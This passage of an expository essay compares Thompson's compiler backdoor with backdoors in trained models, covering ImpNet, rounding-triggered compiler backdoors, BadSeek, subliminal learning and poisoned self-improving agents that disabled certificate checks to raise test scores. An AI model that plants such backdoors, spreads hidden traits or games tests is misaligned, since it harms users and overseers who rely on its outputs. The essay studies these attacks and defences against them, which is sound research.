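The two u's cancel, so the result should be x + y. The program gets all three operations right about 61% of the time (0.85³). If the user repeats the calculation with many different values of u, the most common answer is almost certainly correct. Because the user doesn't ask for x + y directly, an attacker gains nothing by rigging that one answer.

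To use this technique on a model, the defender needs to know how the correct answer to one question relates to the correct answers to others. Suppose the correct output is close to a linear function of n input numbers. To get a safe output for an input x\*, which an attacker may have chosen, the defender picks two random points on a straight line through x\*, runs the model on both, and extrapolates linearly from those outputs to estimate the output at x\*. They repeat this and take the median of the estimates.

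The defender chooses the points so that each, taken alone, is an ordinary random input. A model that is accurate on average will usually be right at these points, even if someone has rigged its answer at x\*. The method needs no labelled data, and the number of queries doesn't grow with n, but small errors at the two points can grow by a factor of roughly n at x\*.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for polynomials, although the errors grow very quickly with the polynomial's degree. They also cover "Fourier-heavy" functions, which combine a limited number of strong, simple patterns. These include shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few inputs. For these functions, the defender uses the suspect model only to identify which patterns matter, then measures each pattern's strength on trusted data and builds a clean model from those measurements.

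All these methods need only black-box access, so customers of a closed service could use them too. The proofs hold however the attacker hid the backdoor, but they assume that the correct answers nearly follow a simple rule and that the inputs have a known distribution. A bank's loan decisions might come close to such a rule, although real applications are not spread evenly over all possible ones. Nobody knows a comparable rule for answering customers' questions in English, and there is no obvious random quantity to add to such a question and subtract from the answer.

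### Does disclosure still help defenders?

Much of the case for openness in software depends on patches being easy to make and distribute. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2019), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe asked when publishing research helps defenders more than attackers. They say this depends on whether attackers would have learned the same thing anyway, how well each side can use the information, how many people will work on defences, whether an effective fix exists, and how hard the fix is to spread. In software, these factors usually favour publication. Attackers often find bugs for themselves, a patch usually solves the problem, and automatic updates deliver the patch.

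Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would help attackers more as AI became more capable. One reason is that some harms from AI affect people and institutions, which developers cannot patch. For example, updating a voice generator will not stop people from believing a forged phone call.

In 2023 Seger and colleagues used this argument against releasing the weights of highly capable models. They added that repairs to models are rarely complete and that flaws spread to whatever people build on a model. Developers often fail to install updates even for ordinary software. People have even less reason to install a safety update that removes something they want, such as an image generator's ability to produce nude art.

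The point about incentives is convincing for misuse, where the person running the model may be the one causing harm. It does not apply to the "blue heron" backdoor, because a company whose model deceives its customers is itself a victim and has good reason to want the flaw fixed.

Advocates of openness reply that defenders need access to models too. In 2019 Rowan Zellers and colleagues built Grover, a model that could write fake news, and found that the best detector of its articles was Grover itself. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen made a similar argument when they published their copy of GPT-2, whose full version OpenAI was then withholding. This argument is a good reason to release a model that forgers will probably use, but it doesn't apply to harms that detection cannot prevent.

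Advocates also reply that openness lets more people make repairs. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*, say security specialists broadly believe that transparency leads to quicker fixes. Seger and colleagues accept that downstream developers can patch some flaws and send the patches back to the original developer.

### One flaw in a closed service and in an open-weight model

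Suppose a researcher tells a company that its closed service gives false answers about blue herons. The company can add a filter within hours and replace the model later. Every customer gets the change at once, including those who never heard about the problem. But customers have to trust the company's account of what it did. If they ask about blue herons and get a correct answer, they still can't tell whether the company removed the backdoor or only added a filter. If the company denies that there is a flaw, customers can't repair the model themselves.

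If the same backdoor is in an open-weight model, the developer can publish a repaired version, which anyone can test and compare with the old one. But nobody can recall the copies that people have already downloaded, as *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) emphasises.

Many people also use modified versions. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) examined 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found large family trees of fine-tuned models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 21% of downloads went to models made by supervised fine-tuning of another model, and 16% to models made by continuing another model's initial training.

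The owner of a modified version can't just switch to the repaired original, because they would lose their own changes. They could repeat their fine-tuning on the repaired model, if they still have the data. They could also try to add the developer's repair to their own weights:

new version = modified version + (repaired original − old original)

The arithmetic for combining two sets of changes is easy when the files have the same structure, but the changes may interfere with each other. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that researchers have no reliable way to certify that a safe model remains safe after local fine-tuning, compression or merging with other changes. The owner would have to test the combined model as if it were new.

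Some owners will never hear about the flaw. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) traced a model whose file could expose a computer to attack when a program loaded it. People had fine-tuned it into 24 other models and used it in 82 applications hosted on Hugging Face, but security warnings appeared only on the original model. A scanner can look for that kind of conventional software flaw in each file, but a backdoor in the weights would probably be harder to trace.

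Owners who do hear about a flaw can act without the developer. NEEDLE requires the weights and the trigger, but no clean model or original training data, so owners could use it even if the developer had gone bankrupt. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) proposes another such repair, for models that have lost some of their safety training through fine-tuning. It is meant for organisations that must decide whether to deploy, block or patch someone else's model without knowing exactly how the supplier trained it.

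If the developer is competent and willing to fix the flaw, a closed service will almost certainly get the repair to more people than open weights would. Open weights are more useful when the developer can't or won't fix it.

### Who has to be told

Software researchers usually report a flaw privately and publish it after the developer has had time to prepare a patch. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) proposed a similar process for models, covering any unexpected behaviour outside a model's intended purpose and design. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) summarised a fuller proposal by 34 authors. It calls for legal protection for researchers who act in good faith and a standard report explaining how to reproduce the flaw and how often it occurs. A central organisation would pass reports to data suppliers, developers, model libraries, app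 makers and government agencies, and eventually to the public.

Different models often share flaws. Seger and colleagues describe an attack that researchers developed on open-weight models, using strings of characters that override a model's safety training. The same method worked on the closed models GPT-4, Bard and Claude. But *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 systems for reporting flaws and found little evidence that AI developers shared reports with competitors. The paper presents a system that lets a researcher send one form to many organisations.

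Reaching the owners of modified models is harder. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) suggests that organisations subscribe to tags, so that Meta, for example, would receive every report tagged "Llama 3.3". Someone who had fine-tuned Llama could presumably subscribe too, but only if they knew about the system and knew which model theirs came from. Longpre and colleagues leave the problem of flaws that spread through fine-tuning to future work.

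Backdoors make this problem worse, because owners need the trigger to test and repair their copies, but anyone else who learns it can use it against unrepaired copies. The operator of a closed service can fix the model before revealing the trigger, but the developer of a popular open-weight model can't warn thousands of owners, many of them anonymous, without in effect telling the public. The developer could release a repaired version first and keep the trigger secret for a while, but an attacker might recover the trigger by comparing the two versions, much as Khilar did.

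## The compiler backdoor and the defences against it

A fix to source code protects users only after a compiler has turned the fixed source into a running program. If someone has tampered with the compiler, it can insert a backdoor into a program whose source is clean. People who read only the source cannot find the backdoor, so p = 0 for each of them in the formula for Linus's law.

### From the Air Force to Bell Labs

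In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted better security in Multics, an operating system sold by Honeywell. Honeywell replied that Multics was already secure enough. To show otherwise, Paul Karger and Roger Schell planted hidden entrances, which they called trap doors, in the system's compiled files. They put a harmless one into the development system at MIT, and Honeywell shipped it to a computer in the Pentagon. Karger and Schell (2002) recall in *Thirty Years Later* that nobody found it until about a year after they published their 1974 report, which hinted at it.

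Customers can remove a trap door of this kind by recompiling from clean source, which replaces the altered file. The Pentagon's contract required Honeywell to supply the source for that purpose. But the 1974 report described a way round this defence. The Multics PL/I compiler was itself written in PL/I, so it compiled its own new versions. A tampered compiler could add a trap door whenever it compiled part of the operating system, and copy the tampering into each new version of the compiler.

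Karger and Schell only suggested this. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, read the suggestion, built a working version, and described it in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984). He credited the idea to an "Unknown Air Force Document", then corrected the reference in a reprint after Karger and Schell gave him a copy of the document.

### Thompson's three stages

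Thompson began with a program that prints its own source code. This sounds impossible, because the program would seem to need a complete copy of itself inside itself. The trick is to store most of the text once and use it twice, which also works in English:

Write out these words, then write them again in quotation marks: "Write out these words, then write them again in quotation marks:"

An instruction can be written so that anyone who follows it writes out the whole instruction again. Thompson pointed out that a program that reproduces itself in this way can carry any amount of extra material, which it copies along with the rest.

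His second stage showed that a compiler can pass on information that its source does not contain. C programmers write some invisible characters as codes, such as \n for a new line. To add \v for a vertical tab, character number 11, they would first write the number 11 in the compiler's source and compile it. The new compiler accepts \v, so they can replace the 11 in the source with \v and compile again. The number is no longer in the source, but every later compiler still produces it because each one gets it from the compiled compiler that built it.

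In the third stage, Thompson used the same process to pass on a backdoor by making two additions to the C compiler. The first changed how the compiler compiled login, the Unix program that checks passwords, so that login accepted a password of Thompson's as well as the user's own. The second used the self-copying trick to insert both additions whenever the compiler compiled a new version of itself. Thompson then restored the original source. Anyone who recompiled the compiler and login from that clean source still got the backdoor in both.

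The programmer Russ Cox asked Thompson for the code in 2023 and ran it on an emulated Unix. *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (Cox, 2023) dates the code to between June 1974 and June 1975. Cox was surprised by how short it is, at 99 lines plus a 20-line script. When he compiled the same clean compiler source with each compiler, a clean one produced a binary of 10,724 bytes and Thompson's produced one of 12,918 bytes. The backdoor left no trace in the source, but anyone who compared the binary with a clean copy would have seen that something was wrong.

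Thompson let one other group at Bell Labs obtain the compiler and watched what happened. He says the group broke the backdoor by accident without finding out what it was. Cox concludes from several accounts that a bug made the compiler grow each time it compiled itself, and that the group noticed the growth and eventually got back to a clean compiler. McIlroy (2021), in *Thompson trojan put into practice*, is impressed that they found the backdoor without looking for it. The accounts differ on how much the group understood, but none describes anyone finding the backdoor by reading the source.

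### Hiding and copying

Thompson's backdoor has two separate properties. It is absent from the source, and it copies itself into later compilers. Suppose an employee adds the "blue heron" backdoor to a company's compiled program. Readers of the source will not see it, but it disappears the next time the program is rebuilt. If the employee tampers with the compiler instead, the backdoor returns at every rebuild until somebody rebuilds the compiler too. Rebuilding everything from clean source fails to remove the backdoor only if the compiler also copies the tampering into the compilers it builds.

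Real attacks have mostly either hidden from the source code or copied themselves, but not both. The xz-utils backdoor stayed out of the readable source but did not copy itself. Malka, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation*, describe the opposite case, a worm called Shai-Hulud that steals a programmer's credentials and spreads to the programmer's other published packages. Anyone can read its code, and rebuilding a package from the original source removes it. Win32.Induc, a virus discovered in 2009, is perhaps the closest to Thompson's attack outside a laboratory. According to Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, it altered copies of the Delphi compiler so that they infected every program they compiled.

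The copying step in Thompson's design was fragile because the compiler had to recognise its own source to reproduce the backdoor. A large enough rewrite of that source could have ended the attack without anyone discovering it. Wheeler warns against relying on such rewrites, since an attacker can have the compiler check for several different passages.

### How far Thompson's moral follows

Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself". This follows only if "totally" is taken very strictly, because writing your own login program would not help if you compiled it with Thompson's compiler. He added that he could have used an assembler, a loader or even the processor's microcode instead, so you would have to create all of those as well, which practically nobody can do.

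The lecture's subtitle suggests that it may be more important to trust the people who wrote the software. That advice is useful against dishonest developers, but honest developers can still distribute a login program with a backdoor because they don't know what their compiler adds. Users would have to trust everyone who wrote one of the tools and everyone who had a chance to replace one. Thompson was right that no amount of reading source code is enough, but this doesn't rule out other kinds of check.

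### Diverse double-compiling

In 1998, Henry Spencer proposed one such check in a very short online post. Wheeler named it diverse double-compiling, proved that it works under stated conditions, and tried it on real compilers.

Two good C compilers will turn a program that prints the sum 2 + 2 into two different files, but both files will print 4 when run. A compiler is also a program, so if two compilers translate the source of a third, they produce two different files that should do the same job. Given the same source to compile, those two files should produce identical output.

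Wheeler's largest test used GCC, the standard compiler on most Linux systems, and a separate compiler from Intel. Let G be the GCC file under suspicion, s its published source and I Intel's compiler, and write c(s, X) for the file that compiler X makes from s. The test has four steps:

1. Compile s with G itself, and check that c(s, G) = G. This confirms that the build is repeatable, but a backdoored compiler passes too.
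2. Compile s with Intel's compiler to get G₁ = c(s, I). This is a working GCC, although the file differs from G because Intel's compiler chose its instructions.
3. Compile s again, this time with G₁, to get G₂ = c(s, G₁).
4. Compare G₂ with G, bit by bit.

If G is honest, G₁ does the same job as G, so

G₂ = c(s, G₁) = c(s, G) = G

and the files match. If G contains Thompson's backdoor, G₁ doesn't, because G had no part in making it. G₂ is then clean as well, and it differs from G. (If an older compiler originally produced G, step 2 uses the source of that older compiler.)

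Wheeler's files matched exactly for GCC 3.0.4, but only after he corrected a build process that copied an old library into the new compiler without recompiling it. He had to build the GCC under test himself because the Linux distribution Fedora had not recorded enough information to recreate the copy it shipped. The experiment shows that the method works on a large compiler, but not that any copy of GCC in actual use was clean.

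He also tested a small Lisp compiler that another researcher had backdoored. The compiler reproduced itself perfectly, as in step 1, but failed the final comparison. The extra code included a search for a login program, which a compiler without a backdoor would not need.

The test works only if the compiler is deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same file. Wheeler's first attempt, with a small compiler called tcc, failed partly because tcc left two bytes of memory unset, so their contents varied. The other compiler must also accept the source and give it the same meaning. Intel's compiler rejected three newer versions of GCC, so Wheeler used an old one.

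Third, the other compiler must not carry the same compromise. De Oliveira Silva and Quintão Pereira (2025) point out in *Certified Compilation based on Gödel Numbers* that the backdoor may survive if both compilers are compromised, but this is hard for an attacker to arrange. Both compromises must have exactly the same effect on s, or the files will differ, and the attacker may not know which second compiler the defender will choose. A cautious defender could also write a second compiler and keep it private, since it only has to compile one program and can be slow and crude.

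De Oliveira Silva and Quintão Pereira want to avoid using the second compiler. They calculate one number from the source and another from the compiled program, and the two match if the translation was faithful. So far their method covers only a subset of C.

A match in Wheeler's test proves that the compiled file corresponds to its source, but not that the source is harmless. In 2003 someone tried to insert a backdoor into the Linux kernel with two lines of code that had a single equals sign where readers would expect a double one. If a compiler's source contained a similar backdoor, G and G₂ would both contain it and still match. An attacker could also put self-copying code into the source of one release and delete it from the next, leaving it only in the compiled files. Wheeler therefore recommends testing every release. People still have to read the source, but after a match their findings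 apply to the compiler that users run.

### Reproducible builds

For programs other than compilers, the usual check is to build the program again and compare the results. This requires a reproducible build, one that gives exactly the same file whenever anyone repeats it from the same source and tools. Many builds aren't reproducible because they record the time, the directory or the user's name. When Cox ran Thompson's code, two backdoored compilers differed in six bytes, only because each contained the name of its own source file.

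If a build is reproducible, outsiders can discover tampering on the developer's machine. Attackers who broke into the software company SolarWinds replaced a source file while the build was running, so the product no longer matched the stored source. Rebuilding from the stored source elsewhere would have produced a file different from the one shipped. Cox describes how the developers of the programming language Go verified Ubuntu's copy of their tools without using Ubuntu. He says almost nobody makes such checks, even for open source systems.

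Agreement between two builders is only as good as the tools they share. A reproducible build is a fixed function of its inputs:

file = B(source, tools)

Suppose Alice and Bob download the same source and the same compromised compiler. Both compute B(source, compromised compiler), so both get the same backdoored file. They can conclude from the match that neither of their machines added anything of its own, but they can't tell whether the compiler is compromised. As with code reviewers who share a blind spot, adding a thousand more people who use the same download doesn't help, because the build is deterministic and gives them all the same backdoored file.

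### Starting from a very small program

Alice and Bob could first build their compiler from source, but they would need a compiler to do it. Every distribution therefore starts from some precompiled programs, called its bootstrap seed. The Guix distribution's seed was once about 250 megabytes, and *Reduced Binary Seed Bootstrap* (2018) called it next to impossible to inspect.

Guix has since replaced those binaries with a 357-byte program, called the seed, which is about 700,000 times smaller. *The Full-Source Bootstrap* reports that more than 22,000 packages are now built from it. The seed turns pairs of hexadecimal digits into the bytes they stand for. Its own source is a commented list of its bytes in that notation, so a person can compare the two by hand. Guix therefore treats the compiled seed as if it were source. The seed builds a slightly more capable tool, which builds another, and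 so on up to a simple C compiler and then the usual Linux tools. At each step, people can read the source of the next tool.

The "almost" in the title of LWN's *The Guix (almost) full-source bootstrap* (2023) is accurate, because the process still runs on an existing processor and operating system kernel, and the builds are directed by a prebuilt Guile interpreter, which is larger than the seed. Somebody also has to read all the source code. But the seed is only 357 bytes, which leaves an attacker little room to hide anything in it.

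Go's developers reduced the problem in another way, by compiling each version of the Go compiler with an earlier release, in a chain that goes back to Go 1.4, whose compiler was written in C. Cox argues that a backdoor can't hide in this process because the compiler never has to compile itself. That is slightly too strong, since the chain still begins with a C compiler, which could contain a backdoor, although anyone can repeat the chain with a different one.

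### A compromise that spread through NixOS

Thompson had said that other tools could carry his attack, and in October 2026 Malka and colleagues demonstrated this on NixOS, a full Linux distribution. They used strip, a small tool that removes unneeded information from finished programs. Strip never reads or writes source code, but NixOS runs it on almost everything it builds.

They assumed an attacker who could replace one of the roughly twenty programs in the bootstrap seed but could not change any source code or build instructions. They put an altered copy of strip into the seed and let NixOS build itself as normal. NixOS rebuilds strip from clean source more than once during this process, and each new copy became infected. The final build tools no longer referred to the seed but still carried the compromise.

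The researchers measured how far the infection spread by building the distribution's graphical installer, which includes 3,791 programs that can be run from a command line. Infected programs printed a harmless message when they started, and 3,790 of the 3,791 did so. The exception was Firefox, whose build instructions skip strip. The infected programs were written in several languages, whereas a compromised C compiler could directly alter only programs written in the languages it compiles. Every package built successfully, and the installer passed all of NixOS's own tests.

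The experiment covered one distribution on one type of processor, and the prototype didn't infect shared libraries, the files of common code that many programs load. Other distributions may not use strip in the same way. The researchers also made their version easy to detect. A real attacker could let it copy itself silently from one strip to the next for years and add a backdoor only to a chosen target. Getting the altered file into the seed would probably be the difficult part.

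Neither of the usual checks would have caught it. Someone who rebuilds NixOS from the same seed gets the same infected files, bit for bit. Double-compiling swaps the compiler but normally uses the same strip on both sides of the comparison, so both results are infected in the same way and match. Wheeler had allowed for this in 2009 by recommending that the word "compiler" cover every component under suspicion, and that the test run on a separate, trusted system. In his own GCC experiment, though, he trusted the assembler, the linker and other helper programs.

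A defender who follows Wheeler's advice has to decide which tools to include. Malka and colleagues examined close to forty tools that NixOS uses in its builds. They concluded that one tool besides strip met all the conditions for carrying such a compromise, and that two more plausibly could. A seed like Guix's should also stop this particular attack, because it contains no ready-made copy of strip for an attacker to replace.

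## How the compiler backdoor carries over to trained models

People compare training with Thompson's compiler because it also turns something people can read into something they can't. The training data and training code correspond to the source code, the training process to the compiler, and the weights to the compiled program. Suppose the company in the "blue heron" example publishes clean training data, but somebody has altered the software that runs the training so that it adds a few poisoned examples as it goes. People who read the published data will find nothing wrong, but the weights will contain the backdoor.

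Training is comparable to compiling, but many models also go through a real compiler afterward. This deep-learning compiler combines the weights with the network's design and produces fast machine code for a particular chip, so an attacker can tamper with either the training or the compilation.

Training also lacks the loop that made Thompson's attack durable, because it produces a model rather than more training software. Altered training software could put a backdoor in every model it produced, but switching to a clean copy would end the attack. The models could not tamper with that copy unless somebody used them to build it.

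People who mention "trusting trust" in discussions of AI often mean only that a backdoor can hide where nobody reads. *Reflections on Trusting Trust & AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, retells all three of Thompson's stages, but its main conclusion about neural networks is that anyone who can change the weights could hide a backdoor in them. The claim that one model can pass a backdoor on to the next is separate, and the evidence for it is much weaker.

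### Hiding a backdoor from people who inspect the model

In *ImpNet*, Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) backdoored a deep-learning compiler in the same way that Thompson's first addition backdoored the C compiler. They altered TVM, a widely used open source compiler, so that it added a small trigger detector to a model while compiling it. When the detector finds the trigger, the compiled model gives an answer the attacker chose. The backdoor worked every time, and accuracy on ordinary inputs did not change.

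In a text model that screened for harmful content, the trigger was a pattern of gaps between repetitions of the word "and". The pattern did not occur in Wikipedia, so ordinary testing would be very unlikely to reveal it. Seven gaps of up to nine tokens each give 9⁷, or about 4.8 million, possible patterns, so a tester who knew the scheme could try them all. The image version had 2³⁰⁰ possible patterns, too many for anyone to try.

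People who inspected the training data, the network's design or the weights would not find the backdoor, because the attack changes none of them. The compiled program does contain evidence: Clifford and colleagues examined one with Ghidra, a tool for analysing compiled software, and found about 600 extra lines in a function of 12,000. They think finding the backdoor this way is generally impractical for anyone who doesn't already know what to look for. A digital signature on the file would not help much either, because it only identifies the supplier, and an honest supplier may have used a compromised compiler.

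*ML models must also think about trusting trust*, a Light Blue Touchpaper blog post about ImpNet, concludes that a trustworthy model needs provenance for everything that went into it. Provenance is evidence of who made something, from what materials and by what process. That advice is sound, but ImpNet would be easier to remove than Thompson's backdoor. TVM compiles models and does not need to compile itself, so a defender could install a clean copy of TVM and recompile the model.

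ImpNet requires a dishonest compiler. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, showed that an honest one is enough if the attacker supplies the model file. Their attack exploits rounding. Imagine a computer that keeps only three significant digits:

(1000 + 4) + 4 → 1000 + 4 → 1000

1000 + (4 + 4) → 1000 + 8 → 1010

Real computers keep more digits but have the same problem, and deep-learning compilers reorder calculations to make models faster. Chen and colleagues found that this reordering changed ordinary models' outputs by less than a millionth and changed none of the decisions they sampled. They then built models that greatly amplify these tiny differences, so that a trigger with no effect before compilation controlled the answer afterwards.

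The backdoor was tested on six models, three compilers and two kinds of hardware. After compilation, the trigger worked 100% of the time, while the original and compiled models always agreed on ordinary inputs. Four backdoor detectors found nothing in the original models. Someone who inspected the compiler would also find nothing, because it was the official version working normally. The backdoor worked only after the model was compiled, so inspectors need to test the compiled model that people run.

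Wheeler's test would be hard to apply to this attack. Uncompromised deep-learning compilers round numbers differently, so their results would not match exactly even for a clean model. The attack also transferred between compilers, so two compiled versions could share the backdoor.

BadSeek, a demonstration from early 2025, placed a backdoor in a model's weights. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* (2025) describes how a programmer altered an open-weight coding model from Alibaba's Qwen family so that it added a malicious script to the web pages it wrote. The programmer trained only the first layer, so that it processed an ordinary prompt as if the prompt also contained an instruction to add the script. The unchanged later layers then acted on that instruction. The training took fewer than 100 example prompts and 30 minutes on one graphics processor.

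BadSeek ran on the same code as the original model, so reviewing the code would not reveal the backdoor, and neither would reading the user's prompt. Anyone with the original weights could see that the first layer had changed. But the post argues that nobody could tell from the weights what the change did, and that a distributor could pass it off as a small improvement or a rounding error. This was somewhat too pessimistic, since Khilar later recovered parts of trigger phrases from such changes in weights, at least in tiny models.

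Schneier (2025), in *An LLM Trained to Create Backdoors in Code*, called the BadSeek demonstration "scary research", and a reader commented that Thompson's lecture had "finally come true". BadSeek resembles Thompson's compiler in that both are programming tools that add something the programmer did not ask for. But Thompson's compiler added its backdoor to machine code, while BadSeek adds one to source code, where a reviewer can see it, so Linus's law may still apply. Review is not a complete defence, because a developer may run the code before anyone reviews it, and the flaw could be as small as one wrong letter in a package's name.

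Inspection tools can themselves be compromised. In *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) altered an add-on network used to interpret models so that it made an unchanged language model insert a chosen line into the code it wrote.

### Fine-tuning a shared base

To reproduce itself as Thompson's did, a backdoor has to appear in the next model even when the people building that model use clean materials. This could happen if they start from the backdoored model's weights, train on data it generated, or use software it wrote.

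The simplest way for a backdoor to pass from one model to another is through fine-tuning, because the developer starts with weights that already contain it. Ahlers and colleagues cite an attack in which a poisoned code model's backdoor survived in models fine-tuned from it on clean data. In the NEEDLE experiments, triggers still worked about two-thirds of the time after ordinary fine-tuning. Since many developers start from the same few base models, one poisoned base model could affect thousands of others.

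Passing on a backdoored model is closer to passing around an infected file than to Thompson's attack. The backdoor remains because nobody has removed it, and a developer can remove it by training a new model from random weights on clean data. Thompson's backdoor survived the equivalent step, rebuilding the compiler from clean source.

### Training on data that an earlier model wrote

Developers often train a new model (the student) to imitate an existing one's answers (the teacher's), a method called distillation. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can pick up a teacher's traits from data that seem unrelated to those traits. They called this subliminal learning.

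In the main experiment, researchers told a teacher model, GPT-4.1, in its instructions that it loved owls, then had it continue lists of numbers. They removed anything that might refer to the trait and fine-tuned a student model, another copy of GPT-4.1, on the remaining numbers. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that such students named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students of a teacher with no favourite. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers. Students trained on numbers from a teacher that gave harmful answers began to give harmful answers too.

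Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspected that the researchers had failed to remove every meaningful reference to the traits, according to Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*. Cloud replied that even the model that wrote the numbers did no better than chance at identifying which ones came from a teacher with the trait. Later evidence from *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* supports Cloud. In that study, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) trained a simple classifier to separate numbers written by a panda-loving teacher from ordinary ones. It scored 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Even a large number of people reading the training data would probably do no better.

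The effect occurred mainly when teacher and student were copies of the same model. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps to explain why, and the main idea takes only a few lines. Suppose both models start with the same weights, and the teacher gets its trait from a small change Δ to them. On the training data, this alters the teacher's outputs by about JΔ, where J is a table showing how much each output moves when each weight moves. If the student takes one small training step to imitate those outputs, its weights move in the direction

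δ = JᵀJΔ

To see whether this takes the student towards the teacher, multiply the two changes together:

Δ · δ = ‖JΔ‖²

The product is a square, so it can't be negative, and a small enough training step never moves the student away from the teacher's trait, even if the data consist only of numbers. If the student starts from different weights, its table J differs from the teacher's. The product is then no longer a square and can be negative, so the guarantee no longer holds.

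The formula also suggests that a well-hidden backdoor would be hard to pass on in this way. If a backdoor has no effect on the data the teacher writes, JΔ is zero and the student learns nothing about it. A love of owls can slightly affect everything a model writes, but the "blue heron" backdoor is supposed to have no effect until someone types the phrase. The experiments on subliminal learning described here tested preferences and general misbehaviour, so they don't show whether a backdoor with a secret trigger could spread through unrelated data.

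An attacker might get round this with a model that recognises when it is writing training data and adds poisoned examples. That would be closer to Thompson's compiler, which recognised its own source. But people could find the poisoned examples in the text.

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that an instruction to love an animal shifts the teacher's internal activity in one main direction, and that the student learns a similar shift. Undoing the student's shift removed more than half of the trait. For four of the 16 animals they tested in Qwen, shifting the original model's activity in the teacher's direction never made it name the animal, and none of these four preferences passed to a student. The directions were also specific to each model. Shifting Olmo's activity in its own direction for a trait made it worse at predicting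 numbers written by a Qwen model with the same trait.

How widely this applies outside the laboratory is uncertain, partly because of how researchers fine-tune the students. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular and cheap method, leaves a block of original weights W₀ unchanged and learns a correction built from two narrow tables, B and A:

W = W₀ + BA

A block of 4,000 by 4,000 weights contains 16 million numbers. If each narrow table has a width, or rank, of 8, the correction needs only 64,000. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that subliminal learning in open-weight models rose and then fell as the rank increased, and vanished when training adjusted all the weights. Blank and colleagues also found subliminal learning only with low-rank training.

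These results make subliminal learning much less worrying for developers who adjust all of a model's weights. They do not settle what happened in GPT-4.1, because OpenAI has not disclosed how its fine-tuning service worked.

The effect also depends on the instructions that accompany a question. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen model, using Qwen's default instructions, on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves. When the test included the same instructions, wolves came up in 50% of the trained model's answers. Without them, the rate was only 13%, close to the original model's 9%, so fine-tuning had in effect turned the default instructions into an accidental trigger.

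Van der Weijden and colleagues confirmed the original finding in Qwen, but the effect varied a great deal. Training a student model on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for Trump raised the share of answers naming Trump from about 0.06% to 78%. When teachers had a preference for dogs, elephants or tigers, students named those animals less often than the comparison students did. Chess moves carried traits less well than numbers did, and a model from Mistral showed almost no effect. Single-digit numbers carried more of the trait than three-digit ones, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

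Other kinds of training material can also carry traits. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), teacher models paraphrased ordinary text, and two of five animal preferences passed strongly to the students. An earlier model can influence a later one even without writing any of its training data. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) used a model with a hidden trait to score a student's answers, and the student picked up the trait in 17 of 48 settings.

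### Using software that an earlier model wrote

Thompson's compiler helped build its own successor, and some AI coding agents now do the same. Roesner and Kohno (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, note that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has largely written its own later versions, with human review. They tested three experimental agents that improve themselves automatically. Each agent attempts a set of programming tasks, studies its mistakes, and rewrites its own tools or instructions, while the underlying language model stays the same.

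Roesner and Kohno played an attacker who could supply the practice tasks but could not touch the agent or the model. The tasks involved fetching web pages from servers whose security certificates the agent had no reason to trust. A program could pass only by turning off the certificate check, which normally prevents an impostor from posing as a website. They then gave the improved agents ten ordinary tasks, three times each, in which turning off the check was unnecessary and unsafe.

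After every reported poisoned run, two of the agents, SICA and Hyperagents, turned off the check in all 30 attempts. The third, the Darwin Gödel Machine, resisted at first because its instructions were to look for general improvements rather than task-specific ones. The attack worked on it only after the researchers changed those instructions, which a real attacker could not have done, and even then with only one of three language models. Agents that practised on clean versions of the tasks never turned off the check.

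Roesner and Kohno then let one contaminated agent of each kind continue improving itself on other tasks. The table shows how many solutions out of 30 were unsafe afterward.

| Agent | Clean tasks | General security tasks | Tasks designed to remove the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine (modified) | 28 | 27 | 8 |
| SICA | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Hyperagents | 30 | 30 | 0 |

Clean practice failed to remove the unsafe habit because nothing in it penalised that habit. The general security tasks included one about certificates, but the agents passed it about half the time by not using their unsafe instructions or tools, so it put little pressure on them to change. Only tasks written by someone who knew about the flaw made much difference, and only Hyperagents deleted the unsafe instruction completely.

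Each new version of these agents was an edited copy of the last, so a bad instruction remained until an edit removed it. Unlike Thompson's compiler, the agents did not reinsert the flaw into clean code.

The flaw was also easy to find, because the agents had written it into their own files in plain English or ordinary code. SICA's committee of three AI reviewers still approved the change. In one run, the part of the agent that proposes improvements described the instruction as bad security practice, but the instruction stayed because it raised the test score. A human reviewer or a standard security scanner would probably have flagged the flaw.

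The researchers had less success with a real backdoor, in which a program would release private data when it received a keyword. The models usually treated the keyword as specific to the practice tasks and did not use it elsewhere. The certificate flaw spread more easily because it was familiar code with a legitimate use. As with the subliminal experiments, a general habit seems much easier to pass on than a secret rule.

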